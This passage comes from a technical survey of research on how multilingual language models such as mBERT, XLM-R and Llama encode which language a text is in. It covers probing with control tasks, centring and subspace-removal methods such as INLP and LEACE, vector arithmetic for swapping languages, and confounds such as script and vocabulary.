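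A successful probe proves that the vectors contain information about the language and that a linear rule can extract it. This is a modest finding because the input tokens already identify the language. mBERT computes its vectors from the input alone, so a layer cannot add information about the language and can only make the existing information easier or harder to extract.

Wu and Dredze's classifier reached 96% accuracy at layer 0, using the token embeddings alone. The same score at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that the twelve layers computed the language. They may only have preserved information that was already in the embeddings, which is easy when each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

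Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe a related problem. If a model's vectors lose none of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, so its success may reflect the probe's own learning. To measure this, they gave probes a task with random answers. Their real task was to identify parts of speech in English from the vectors of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. *Walk* might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can solve this only by memorizing words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

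| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe does almost as well on the random task as on the real one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. This is a reason to prefer simple linear probes, like those of Wu and Dredze and of Libovický and colleagues, although even a linear probe can memorize a lot.

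Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there. A small difference between two layers of mBERT in how accurately a probe identifies the language could have the same cause.

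A control task is harder to apply to language identification because the real task is already close to a lookup. The token *nez*, for example, is nearly always French. One could divide mBERT's vocabulary at random into 99 invented "languages" and train a probe to name the group of a single token. If the probe did much better on the real languages, that would mean French tokens share something that makes them easy to group. A stricter test would use tokens absent from the probe's training data, which it couldn't have memorized. Neither Wu and Dredze nor Libovický and colleagues report such a test.

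*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method because random labels create a rather trivial task that doesn't look like natural language. A lookup table of training words and their labels solves it optimally, with no learned parameters. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one probing method last, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe, not the model's vectors. Researchers still use control tasks, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does for parts of speech.

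Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, with random parameters. The copy still gives each token its own fixed vector, so the probe would probably identify many languages. Only the difference in the probe's accuracy between the trained and untrained models would show what training contributed. Layer 0 can't replace this baseline, because training also shaped mBERT's embeddings. The two mBERT studies don't report results for an untrained model either.

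Even perfect baselines would not show whether mBERT *uses* the language information in its vectors. To test this, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the predictions change.

### Training mBERT against the classifier

Libovický and colleagues also tried to make mBERT forget the language. They continued its training on masked words, without the next-sentence task, and attached language classifiers to its layers. The classifiers learned to identify the language as usual. But between each classifier and mBERT they placed a "gradient-reversal layer", which flips the sign of the corrections that the classifier sends back. The two sides therefore had opposite aims:

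- classifiers: reduce the language error
- mBERT: reduce the word-prediction error and increase the language error

They then measured how well a classifier could read the language from the altered model, and how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation:

| Measure | Vector | Original mBERT | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | front marker | 0.935 | 0.796 |
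| Language identification | average of tokens | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Translation search | front marker | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Translation search | average of tokens | 0.776 | 0.755 |

The training made the language harder to read from the front marker but hardly affected the sentence averages. The marker's score of 0.796 is still nearly sixty times what guessing among 73 languages would give. That score comes from the best layer, so the language may be harder to read from the others. Translation search got slightly worse, so losing language information didn't make the vectors better at matching meanings.

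Libovický and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the language signal comes from function words, such as *the* and *of*, and from sentence structure. But part of the fall at the front marker might come from dropping the next-sentence task. Without that task, the marker had no prediction of its own to make, so it was much freer to change. The token vectors needed to keep some information about the language, because mBERT still had to fill gaps with words of the right language. Continuing the training without the adversarial classifiers would show how much of the fall this explains, but the study reports no such comparison.

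### What recent work on generative models adds

Martins and Dunn ran a similar test on all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 languages and trained a linear classifier on four fifths of them. Macro F1 on the rest was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 in all the others. They say this challenges earlier claims that the middle layers of such models are language-neutral.

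It refutes the strongest version of those claims, in which the middle layers discard the language, but not the weaker version, in which they represent translations similarly. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Lopo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between the vectors for translations (1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction), although a linear probe could identify the language. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may also contain concepts shared between languages.

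The scores also suggest that the classifier gets much of its information from the tokens. Llama 3.2 1B officially supports only eight languages, yet the classifier can tell about 200 apart. Thai, which is supported and is the only language in the dataset written in Thai script, scores 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer. Hindi is also supported but shares its script with several other languages in the test, and never scores above 0.77.

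Another of their experiments removes this clue. They collected about 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence in front of each one and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. Its tokens were the same every time, so any change had to come from the context. The context moved the vectors relative to the language averages, least in the first and last layers. This is better evidence than the classifier's results that the model carries language information from one sentence to the next.

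How far the vectors moved towards a particular language is less certain. The language averages came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news sites. In the last layer, 97% of the sentences with a Portuguese context were closest to the French average, so in that layer the averages seem to be a poor guide to the language of the news sentences.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares two ways of identifying the language of a generative model's middle layers, using up to twelve models and 27 languages. The geometric method models each language as a cloud of vectors and calculates which cloud a new vector most likely belongs to. The decoding method passes a middle-layer vector through the model's output table, as if it came from the last layer, and checks which language the resulting words are in.

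The two methods often gave different results for the same vectors. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the geometric method assigned more probability to the language of the question, while direct decoding assigned more to English. The gap was largest from halfway to three quarters of the way through the layers, and was especially clear in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The methods rarely agreed throughout training in the two models whose training the team could follow.

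This is possible because the methods compare the vector with different things. A vector can lie among other French vectors and still have its largest dot products with the output embeddings of English words. The output table is also designed for the last layer, so it may give misleading results for a middle layer. When the team applied a learned correction before using the table, the share of English fell, but that may be because the correction pushes the vector towards the model's final answer.

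Bayazit and colleagues don't claim that either method is right, since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. But their results undermine a common argument that multilingual models "think in English", because that argument often rests on decoding alone. They tested only generative models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the two methods also disagree on mBERT.

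## Can the language part of a vector be separated, removed or exchanged?

A classifier can read the language from mBERT's vectors, but its success says little about how the vectors store it. Libovický and colleagues propose a simple arrangement, in which every sentence vector is a sum:

v = language part + language-neutral part

The language part is roughly the same for all sentences in a language, and the language-neutral part represents meaning in the same way in every language. If this is right, subtracting the language part should make the vectors of translations more similar, and replacing the French part with the Spanish part should turn a French vector into a Spanish one. Both operations change the vectors, so researchers can also use them to test whether mBERT uses the language information when it predicts words.

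In Gonen and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, the language part can vary from token to token, but only along a fixed set of directions, which they call the language subspace. The neutral part is at right angles to all of these directions.

### Subtracting the language mean

The simplest way to estimate the language part is to average many vectors from the same language. This average is called the language mean or centroid. Libovický and colleagues reason that function words and other frequent features of a language appear in most of its sentences and so dominate the average, while meanings differ from sentence to sentence and mostly cancel out.

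In the earlier example of *nose* and *milk*, the subtraction works perfectly:

| Prompt | Vector | Language mean | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nose* into French | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *milk* into French | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| *nose* into Spanish | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *milk* into Spanish | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the nearest vector to French *nose* is French *milk*, at a distance of 2. Afterwards, it is Spanish *nose*, at a distance of 0.

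The result depends on computing the means from words with a similar mix of meanings in both languages. Suppose three quarters of the French vectors used for the mean represent *nose* and three quarters of the Spanish ones represent *milk*. The means become (5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5), and subtracting them moves the French *nose* to (0, 0.5), the Spanish *nose* to (0, 1.5) and the Spanish *milk* to (0, −0.5). The French *nose* is now equally far from both Spanish words, because the subtraction has removed some of the meaning along with the language.

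Libovický and colleagues computed the means from the Wikipedia sentences that they used to train their language classifiers. They then repeated their two main tests with the centred vectors, meaning the vectors after subtraction:

| Vectors | Language identification, original | Centred | Translation search, original | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, average of tokens | 0.960 | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.838 |
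| mBERT, front marker | 0.935 | 0.867 | 0.639 | 0.684 |
| XLM-R, average of tokens | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.923 |

Both test results changed in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But even with all the language means now zero, a classifier still picks the right one of 73 languages 85% of the time, so the vectors still contain a great deal of language information.

A linear classifier can tell two groups apart even when their means are equal, if their values are spread differently. Suppose nine French vectors have the value −1 along one axis and a tenth has 9, while nine Spanish vectors have the value 1 and a tenth has −9. Both means are zero, but a rule that labels negative values French and positive values Spanish is right 90% of the time. A constant offset is therefore only one of the ways mBERT's vectors differ between languages.

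Centring removes language information much more thoroughly from static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Libovický and colleagues tested static embeddings for 44 languages, aligned using bilingual dictionaries. A classifier identified the language with 99.5% accuracy before centring and 2.3% afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

mBERT's figure of 0.853 is much higher than the one in an earlier version of the study, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019), where centring cut the accuracy for token averages from 0.919 to 0.285. The adversarially trained model scored 0.230 in that version and 0.951 in the later one. The earlier experiment covered all of mBERT's languages, not just the 73 it shares with XLM-R, but the results for the front marker are identical in both versions, so the difference probably comes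 from how the team computed or classified the averages. The earlier results suggested that the language part was little more than a constant shift, but the later ones don't support that.

Centring is also limited in practice because one must know a sentence's language to subtract the right mean, which makes the classification test artificial. Libovický and colleagues point out that the subtraction could even add language information, because the vector they subtract depends on the language label.

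They also fitted a linear map from the other language's vectors to the English ones, using 500 to 3,000 translated sentences for each language pair. Such a map can rotate and stretch the vectors as well as shift them. Errors in translation search fell from 22.4% with the original vectors to 16.2% with centring and 1.7% with the map. If the languages' vectors differed only by a constant shift, centring would have done about as well as the map. However, the map had the advantage of learning from translations of the same kind of news text as the test.

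### Why did centring make retrieval worse elsewhere?

*Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite result for the same subtraction on mBERT's eighth layer. On Tatoeba, a test set of up to 1,000 sentences per language with English translations, centring lowered accuracy in ten of eleven languages and left Thai unchanged. Accuracy fell the most for Vietnamese, from 61.0% to 51.2%. On the other test set, BUCC, centring lowered the scores for all four languages.

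A third study makes the conflict sharper. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, also used mBERT and Tatoeba, and found a small gain. The Tatoeba figures below are averages over languages:

| Study | Test sentences | Text used for the means | Original | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libovický and colleagues | news, 6 languages | Wikipedia | 77.6% | 83.8% |
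| Liu and colleagues | Tatoeba, 11 languages | the test data | 48.4% | 45.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Tatoeba, 36 languages | web text | 37.5% | 39.6% |

The choice of Tatoeba can't explain the loss by itself, since two studies used it and got different results. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to errors in the estimated means. They also tried adding the difference between the two means to one side, which moves an English vector to the French region and leaves the French vectors where they are. This method uses the same means, but it improved scores for eight of the eleven Tatoeba languages and every BUCC score.

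Their explanation turns on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Centred vectors are short, so a small error can change their direction a lot. Suppose the French mean is (10, 0, 0) and the other two numbers encode meaning. An English sentence has the French translation (10, 0.5, 0), and an unrelated French sentence is (10, 2, 2). A slightly wrong English mean leaves an error of 0.5 in the last number of the English vector:

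| Method | English vector | Cosine with the translation | Cosine with the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides centred | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | **1.00** |
| English vector moved to French | (10, 0.5, 0.5) | **0.999** | 0.979 |

After centring, the closest match is the wrong sentence, because it happens to lie in the same direction as the error. When the long French component is present, the same error barely changes the vector's direction, so the translation is the closest match.

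This accounts for the difference between the two operations, but it doesn't explain why centring did worse than leaving the vectors alone in one study and better in the other two. Liu and colleagues computed the means from the test data itself, in which every sentence is paired with its translation. The two samples should therefore match closely in topic, and their means should be more suitable than means from outside text. If a large error still remained, perhaps no single offset suits all the sentences. The studies also differ in languages and other details, so the conflict remains unresolved. Running one model on one test set with means from several sources would show how much the choice of means matters.

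The gains from moving vectors were small too. On Tatoeba, average accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 48.8%, because it fell for Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese. In dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words, centring the vectors improved mBERT's transfer from English to other languages, but moving them did not. In that experiment, Liu and colleagues centred the vectors during both training and testing but moved them only during testing.

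### Searching one language or many

All three studies looked for a translation among sentences of a single language, which is a poor test of whether the language part has been removed. Every candidate has the same language part, so that part doesn't affect their ranking as long as it is at right angles to the meaning parts and the meaning parts are equally long. In the *nose* and *milk* example, a search restricted to Spanish succeeds even without the subtraction. The subtraction can improve such a search only when the vectors don't fully meet these two conditions.

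The language part matters much more when candidates in several languages are ranked together. Xie and colleagues tested this on LAReQA, which has answers in up to eleven languages, using mBERT after training on questions and answers in all eleven. Centring raised mean average precision, which is high when the relevant answers rank near the top, from 23.4% to 44.7%.

Their own method did slightly better, at 45.9%. It takes the mean vector of each language, removes what these means have in common and finds the directions along which they still differ. It then deletes those directions from every vector. For French and Spanish in the example, the only such direction is the language axis. If some French vectors had 4 on that axis and others 6, subtracting the mean of 5 would leave −1 and 1, while deleting the axis would leave 0 for all. The same deletion applies to every language, so a user doesn't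 need to know which language a sentence is in.

The method was also more accurate than centring on Tatoeba, with 44.6% against 39.6% for mBERT and 65.1% against 61.1% for XLM-R. For XLM, centring lowered accuracy from 28.1% to 27.1%, but deleting the shared directions raised it to 33.2%. Centring can therefore fail even when the vectors contain removable language information.

Even so, a strong preference for answers in the question's language remained. In a version of LAReQA with only one correct answer in the pool, precision was originally 84.6% when that answer was in the question's language and 5.9% when it wasn't. Deleting the directions changed these figures to 81.6% and 23.8%. Newer search models are still compared with centring and with a related method that deletes the strongest directions of each language separately, for example in *SHIFT* (2026).

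### Iterative nullspace projection

Gonen and colleagues let classifiers find the language directions. They used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors. For language, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to identify the language of each vector. The classifier has one row of weights per language, and all the directions that these rows can form together make up its *rowspace*.
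2. Delete from every vector its component in the rowspace. What remains lies in the *nullspace*, where every dot product with the classifier's rows is zero, so the classifier can no longer tell the languages apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It often still succeeds, because there are usually several directions that reveal the language.
4. Delete its rowspace too, and continue until new classifiers do no better than guessing or a fixed number of rounds is over.

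With a single row w of length 1, the deletion in step 2 is

nullspace part = x − (w · x) w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the dot product is 7. The rowspace part is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) as the nullspace part. The dot product of w with this remainder is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

After all the rounds, two matrices summarise the result. P(N) keeps only the part of a vector that no classifier used, and P(R) keeps only the part that some classifier did use. The two parts are at right angles and add up to the original vector:

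h = P(N) h + P(R) h

Gonen and colleagues ran 20 rounds on tokens from TED talks in 15 languages, once for the final-layer vectors and once for the output embeddings. Each round can delete up to 15 directions, so the "language subspace" could have up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. Part of a subspace that large may encode properties that only correlate with language.

They then clustered random TED words again and computed the V-measure against the language labels:

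| Vectors | Original | Language subspace only | Language subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Final layer | 80.5% | 90.35% | 11.4% |

The rise in the language subspace is less surprising than the fall outside it, since INLP used the language labels to choose the subspace's directions. The fall is more informative because it shows that something in the deleted directions caused most of the clustering.

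The remainder may still contain information about language despite its V-measure of 11.4%. mBERT's Wikipedia paragraph vectors clustered just as poorly by language, yet a linear classifier identified the language almost every time. The comparison isn't exact, because INLP specifically removes information that linear classifiers can use, but Gonen and colleagues don't report how well a new classifier did after the last round.

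A nonlinear classifier may identify the language even better after INLP. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Such a network can use combinations of a vector's numbers that no single direction reveals, such as whether two of them have the same sign. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this result, because INLP is designed to block only linear classifiers. Nobody has shown that language in mBERT behaves like gender in those word vectors, but INLP's guarantee is limited to linear classifiers there too.

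INLP may also remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiment with a single projection that removed the direction between the two groups' means. This kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

### What mBERT predicts without the language subspace

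Gonen and colleagues also deleted the language subspace to test whether mBERT uses it. They took the vectors of 6,000 random tokens in English sentences and deleted the subspace from these vectors, from the output embeddings, or from both. mBERT then ranked its vocabulary for each token, and a classifier decided which of the predicted words were English.

| Language subspace removed from | English in top 1 | English in top 10 | English in top 50 | Similarity to the original word |
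|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 92.1% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 0.471 |
| output embeddings | 90.6% | 52.0% | 43.7% | 0.443 |
| final-layer vectors | 90.8% | 48.4% | 40.3% | 0.460 |
| both | 86.8% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 0.438 |

The last three rows differ because the team ran INLP separately on the vectors and the embeddings and found different directions. If both deletions had used the same matrix, the rows would be identical, because deleting a direction from either side of a dot product has the same effect as deleting it from both. Deleting both sets of directions removed the most English.

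Noise could also reduce the share of English, since most of mBERT's vocabulary isn't English and damaged vectors would produce random tokens. The last column therefore gives the average cosine similarity between the original word and the ten highest-ranked predictions, measured with separate word vectors that place translations close together. The average fell only from 0.471 to 0.438, so most of the new predictions must still have been related to the original word.

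For *mother*, the original top ten included *father*, *native*, *Mary*, *true* and *the*. After both deletions, these were gone, and the Russian, Greek and Polish words for "mother" now appeared alongside the German, Dutch and Spanish ones. In this case, the predictions became less English and closer in meaning to *mother*.

Two more comparisons would strengthen the evidence. Without the similarity for random pairs of words, it's hard to judge how good 0.438 is. The original word usually stays in the top ten, where its similarity of 1 to itself contributes about 0.1 to each average. Deleting an equal number of random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to language.

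The first prediction was still English 86.8% of the time. This does not necessarily mean the method failed, because the tokens were visible and mBERT's training includes predicting a visible token as itself. In the paper's four examples, *mother*, *sometimes*, *visited* and *beginning*, the original word remains in first place. A word's own output embedding can match its vector best even without the language directions, because the two share so much else. Masked tokens would make a better test, since mBERT would then have to predict *milk* or *lait* from the context alone.

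### Exchanging one language for another

Instead of removing the language part, one can replace it. Gonen and colleagues averaged the output embeddings of random tokens from each language and translated a word with

new vector = e(word) − mean(source language) + mean(target language)

They then ranked the vocabulary by dot product with the new vector. In the two-axis example, the output embedding of *nez* is (1, 1), and the means are (1, 0) for French and (−1, 0) for Spanish. Subtracting the French mean and adding the Spanish mean gives (−1, 1), the embedding of *nariz*. *Nariz* scores 2, while *nez* and *leche* score 0 and *lait* scores −2.

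With one fixed vector per language, the right translation came first for 10.5% of the 2,851 pairs from the template test and in the top ten for 46.3%. Taking the nearest output embeddings had given 3.6% and 24.4%. The fixed vectors improved the rank of the translation for about 90% of the pairs. This is good evidence that many words of a language share an offset in the embedding table.

The template did much better, with 44.9% and 70.3%. Gonen and colleagues conclude that most of mBERT's knowledge of translations is stored nonlinearly. That may be true, but the arithmetic uses only the embedding table, while the template runs all twelve layers on an explicit translation prompt. Part of the gap could come from what the layers add, whether it is stored linearly or not.

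In a t-SNE plot, the exchanged vectors were completely mixed, while the vectors at the mask had clustered by target language. Each English word has one exchanged copy per target language, and the copies differ only by the differences between the language means. Since the copies don't group by language in the plot, these differences are probably small compared with the distances between words.

### Moving a whole sentence

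Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, made the exchange inside the network. They gave mBERT an English sentence with no masks, stopped at a chosen layer and changed the vector h at every position:

h + α × (mean of target language − mean of English)

The remaining layers then ran as usual and mBERT predicted a token at each position. The weight α sets how far the vectors move. To measure the effect, the team counted the predicted tokens that belong only to the target language, as a share of all predicted tokens except those that both languages use. With the change at layer 10, this conversion rate was:

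| Direction | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.417 | 0.757 | 0.963 |
| French to English | 0.496 | 0.601 | 0.731 |
| English to Greek | 0.621 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| English to Swahili | 0.153 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Swahili to English | 0.147 | 0.656 | 0.936 |

Adding one fixed vector changes the language of most of the output, so mBERT's later layers use language information. Gonen and colleagues showed that the final step, which turns a vector into a word, uses it too.

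The output is hardly a translation, however. With a small weight, a sentence about a girl across town became "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". The function words *qui*, *est* and *la* are French, and the rest is English. With the largest weight, the output was mostly commas. This fits Libovický and colleagues' idea that frequent words dominate the language mean. If they do, moving vectors far towards the French mean also moves them towards the most common French tokens.

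The conversion rate can't detect this collapse because it ignores tokens that both languages use, including commas and 3,911 of the 8,552 French tokens in the data. Liu and colleagues also compared the output with human translations, using a score based on how many of the output's words appear in those translations. Even with the best layer and weight for each direction, the scores ranged from 7.8 to 23.2 out of 100. They acknowledge that existing methods for translating without parallel text do better.

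The exchange was slightly more useful for transferring a skill. Liu and colleagues trained mBERT on English examples of XNLI, then moved the vectors of other languages at layer 6 during testing. With a separate weight for each language, average accuracy in the eleven other languages rose from 61.8% to 62.2%. Accuracy fell slightly in Spanish and French. The researchers suspect this is because these languages share many tokens with English, and a token with the same meaning in both languages may not need to move.

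### Language subspaces in XLM-R

Chang and colleagues tested whether XLM-R's vectors for different languages have the same arrangement apart from their means. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean and the directions along which the language's vectors vary most. The median language had 335 such directions, out of 768 dimensions.

They then projected the vectors of one language onto various subspaces and measured how much worse XLM-R became at predicting words. Projecting onto the language's own subspace made predictions only slightly worse, which means that this subspace contains most of what the model needs. Using another language's subspace made them much worse. But when they shifted that subspace to pass through the first language's mean, projecting in the middle layers hurt predictions only moderately more than using the language's own subspace did.

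A direct comparison of the subspaces, ignoring their means, gave a similar answer. In layer 8, the difference between Spanish and Chinese was about as large as that produced by rotating a subspace by two degrees, or by stretching or shrinking it by a factor of 1.53 along each axis. From layer 6 to layer 11, the average difference between languages matched a rotation of less than five degrees. This supports the additive hypothesis better than the retrieval scores do, at least for XLM-R, because it compares the whole spread of the vectors. But as Chang and colleagues point out, similar spreads don't guarantee that a direction has the same meaning in two languages.

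They also exchanged languages. Moving the vectors from mean A to mean B increased the share of predicted tokens from language B. Adding a projection onto B's subspace increased it further:

new vector = mean(B) + projection onto B's directions of (x − mean(A))

The projection helps where the vectors of sentences in A vary along a direction in which those of B hardly vary. Moving the mean leaves that variation in place, so XLM-R may predict tokens outside B. The projection removes the variation by setting all the vectors to B's mean along such directions.

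With both steps, the share of tokens from the target language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The starting value is 10% because vocabularies overlap. These are averages over layers and language pairs, and the results varied widely between pairs. They don't measure how many of the tokens have the right meaning.

The part of a vector that languages share encodes more than meaning. Chang and colleagues found directions that encode a token's position in the text, and others that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, in much the same way across languages. Subtracting the language mean doesn't remove these directions, which may be one reason centred vectors are still poor at finer judgements of meaning. When Libovický and colleagues used the similarity between a sentence and its machine translation to predict the translation's quality, the correlation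 for centred mBERT vectors was only 0.005.

### Erasing language from image search

A language direction can be easy to find without being what makes a model work badly in some languages. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested this on MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, two models that match images with captions in many languages. Both do much worse in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu than in languages such as English and French. A linear classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector more than 99% of the time.

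Averaging the vectors of the same caption in six well-supported languages raised MetaCLIP-2's accuracy from 78.1% to 95.5%. One possible explanation was that averaging cancels the language parts, which gave a reason to expect that erasing them would also help.

To test it, they used LEACE, a formula for the smallest change to the vectors that stops any linear classifier from doing better than guessing. They also deleted twelve random directions as a control. These are the average accuracies in the five weaker languages:

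| Change to the caption vectors | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.1% | 21.7% |
| language erased with LEACE | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| 12 random directions deleted | 43.6% | 21.8% |

LEACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to 3–5%, but it improved image search no more than deleting random directions did. INLP gave similar results. After INLP deleted 128 directions, the classifier still reached 47% on MetaCLIP-2 and 50% on SigLIP-2, and accuracy in the weaker languages changed by no more than 1.5 points.

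The design may explain part of this. Each search covers captions in one language only, so all the candidates have roughly the same language part, and it can have little effect on their ranking. A search over captions in many languages at once, like LAReQA, might have benefited more.

A different intervention did help. Han and colleagues replaced the vector of a caption's end marker, three layers before the end of the text encoder, with the one from the English version of the same caption. MetaCLIP-2's accuracy in the weaker languages rose from 44.1% to 73.4%. With the end marker of a random English caption, it fell to 7.7%. The gain therefore came from the content of the matching caption and not from making the vector look English. The encoder seems to capture too little of a caption's meaning in these languages, and subtracting a language direction can't add the missing meaning.

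Han and colleagues also tried to erase language nonlinearly, but their method didn't work well enough to show whether nonlinear traces matter. They leave open whether encoders trained only on text, such as mBERT, behave the same way.

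## Is it the language that is encoded, or its script, vocabulary and topics?

A French text and a Russian one differ in several ways at once. They have different letters, different tokens and different word order, and on Wikipedia they often cover different subjects. Any of these differences could produce the clusters and language directions that researchers find in mBERT. To isolate one of them, researchers need texts that differ in that respect and in as few others as possible:

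| Possible cue | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Script | the same sentences of one language in two scripts |
| Shared tokens | a language paired with a copy of itself that has the same grammar and content but different tokens |
| Function words | the same sentences with and without words such as *the* and *of* |
| Word order | the same sentences in their normal order and in a changed one |
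| Family resemblance | related languages in different scripts, against unrelated languages in the same script |
| Topics | translations of the same texts |

These comparisons never fully isolate one factor. Changing the script, for example, also replaces almost every token. mBERT receives token numbers, not the shapes of letters, so for the model two scripts are just two sets of tokens that seldom appear together.

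### Families and scripts

Libovický and colleagues averaged each model's representations for each language and clustered the averages. The clusters matched language families better than chance, with a V-measure of 82.4% for mBERT and 69.3% for XLM-R, against 62.1% at random. mBERT was therefore about half of the way from chance to a perfect match, and XLM-R about a fifth of the way.

But languages in a family usually have much else in common. Spanish and Italian have the same alphabet, many of the same word pieces and similar word order. Rama, Beinborn and Eger (2020), in *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals*, removed some of these cues by giving mBERT single words without a sentence around them. They defined the distance between two languages as the average cosine distance between their words for the same N concepts:

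distance(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ d(word for concept k in A, word for concept k in B)

The NorthEuraLex list covered 54 of mBERT's languages, and a shorter list of 207 concepts covered 99. Single words have no word order, and the shared concepts keep the topic constant. Function words can contribute little, at least in NorthEuraLex, which is mostly nouns and verbs. Even so, the family tree that the team built from these distances was close to linguists' own. Common ancestry explained the distances best, ahead of geography, and grammatical similarity explained them worst.

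Topics and word order in the input are therefore not necessary for the family pattern. Shared vocabulary could still produce much of it, because related languages often have similar words for the same thing. A stricter test would compare Urdu's distance from Hindi, a close relative in a different script, with its distance from Arabic, an unrelated language in a similar script. mBERT's confusion of Arabic with Hebrew in the naming test is only weak evidence on this question, because it may come from the two languages' names.

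*Universal and Independent* (2022) compares family and script more directly, but it tests how well probes can read grammatical categories from mBERT and XLM-R, not how well they can identify the language. Across many languages, the probes' scores differed significantly between language families (p = 0.0005 for both models) but not between scripts (p = 0.52 for mBERT and 0.39 for XLM-R). The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that script has no effect.

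In XLM-R, the answer seems to depend on the layer. Chang and colleagues plotted the vectors of 88 languages on the first two discriminant axes, which they computed without any information about families or scripts. The languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. This makes sense because the early layers are close to the input tokens and the last layer is close to where the model chooses an output token. Language clusters in XLM-R's final-layer vectors may therefore owe more to script than clusters in the middle layers do.

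The pattern is stable across the middle layers, as axes computed for layer 8 gave nearly the same picture for layers 5 to 9. But Chang and colleagues judged the grouping by eye, and 52 of their 88 languages are Indo-European. *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings* (2021) had already applied the same kind of analysis to mBERT and XLM-R and, according to Chang and colleagues, also found language families on the axes.

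### Romance languages and two varieties of Chinese

Script can't be the only cue to language in mBERT's final layer. When Gonen and colleagues plotted random words from TED talks, the Romance languages were well separated in the last layer, even though they all use the Latin alphabet, and less separated in the output embeddings. Chinese from Taiwan and Chinese from the mainland were also well separated in the last layer, but not in the output embeddings. The researchers suggest that the higher layers use "subtler cues", such as differences in topic or syntax.

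More simply, a model could separate the Taiwan and mainland varieties of Chinese by their script. Taiwan uses traditional characters and the mainland simplified ones, but many characters are the same in both. A shared character such as 人 ("person"), like *chat* in French and English, has only one output embedding, so only its vectors in later layers can differ between the varieties. A single character elsewhere in the sentence that only one variety uses, such as the plural ending 們 (simplified to 们), could be enough to separate the two.

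Software can convert traditional characters to simplified ones, so this would be easy to test. If the two groups merged after conversion, the characters would have been the cue. If they stayed apart, the cause would have to be word choice, syntax or topic. Topic is less likely here than on Wikipedia, because most TED transcripts in other languages are translations of the same English talks.

### A copy of English with new tokens

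The most controlled experiments use an artificial language. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, split English sentences into tokens and added 2,048 to each token's number. In "He ate wild honey", the number for the token *He* changes from 195 to 2,243. The result, Fake-English, has the grammar, word frequencies and content of English but none of its tokens.

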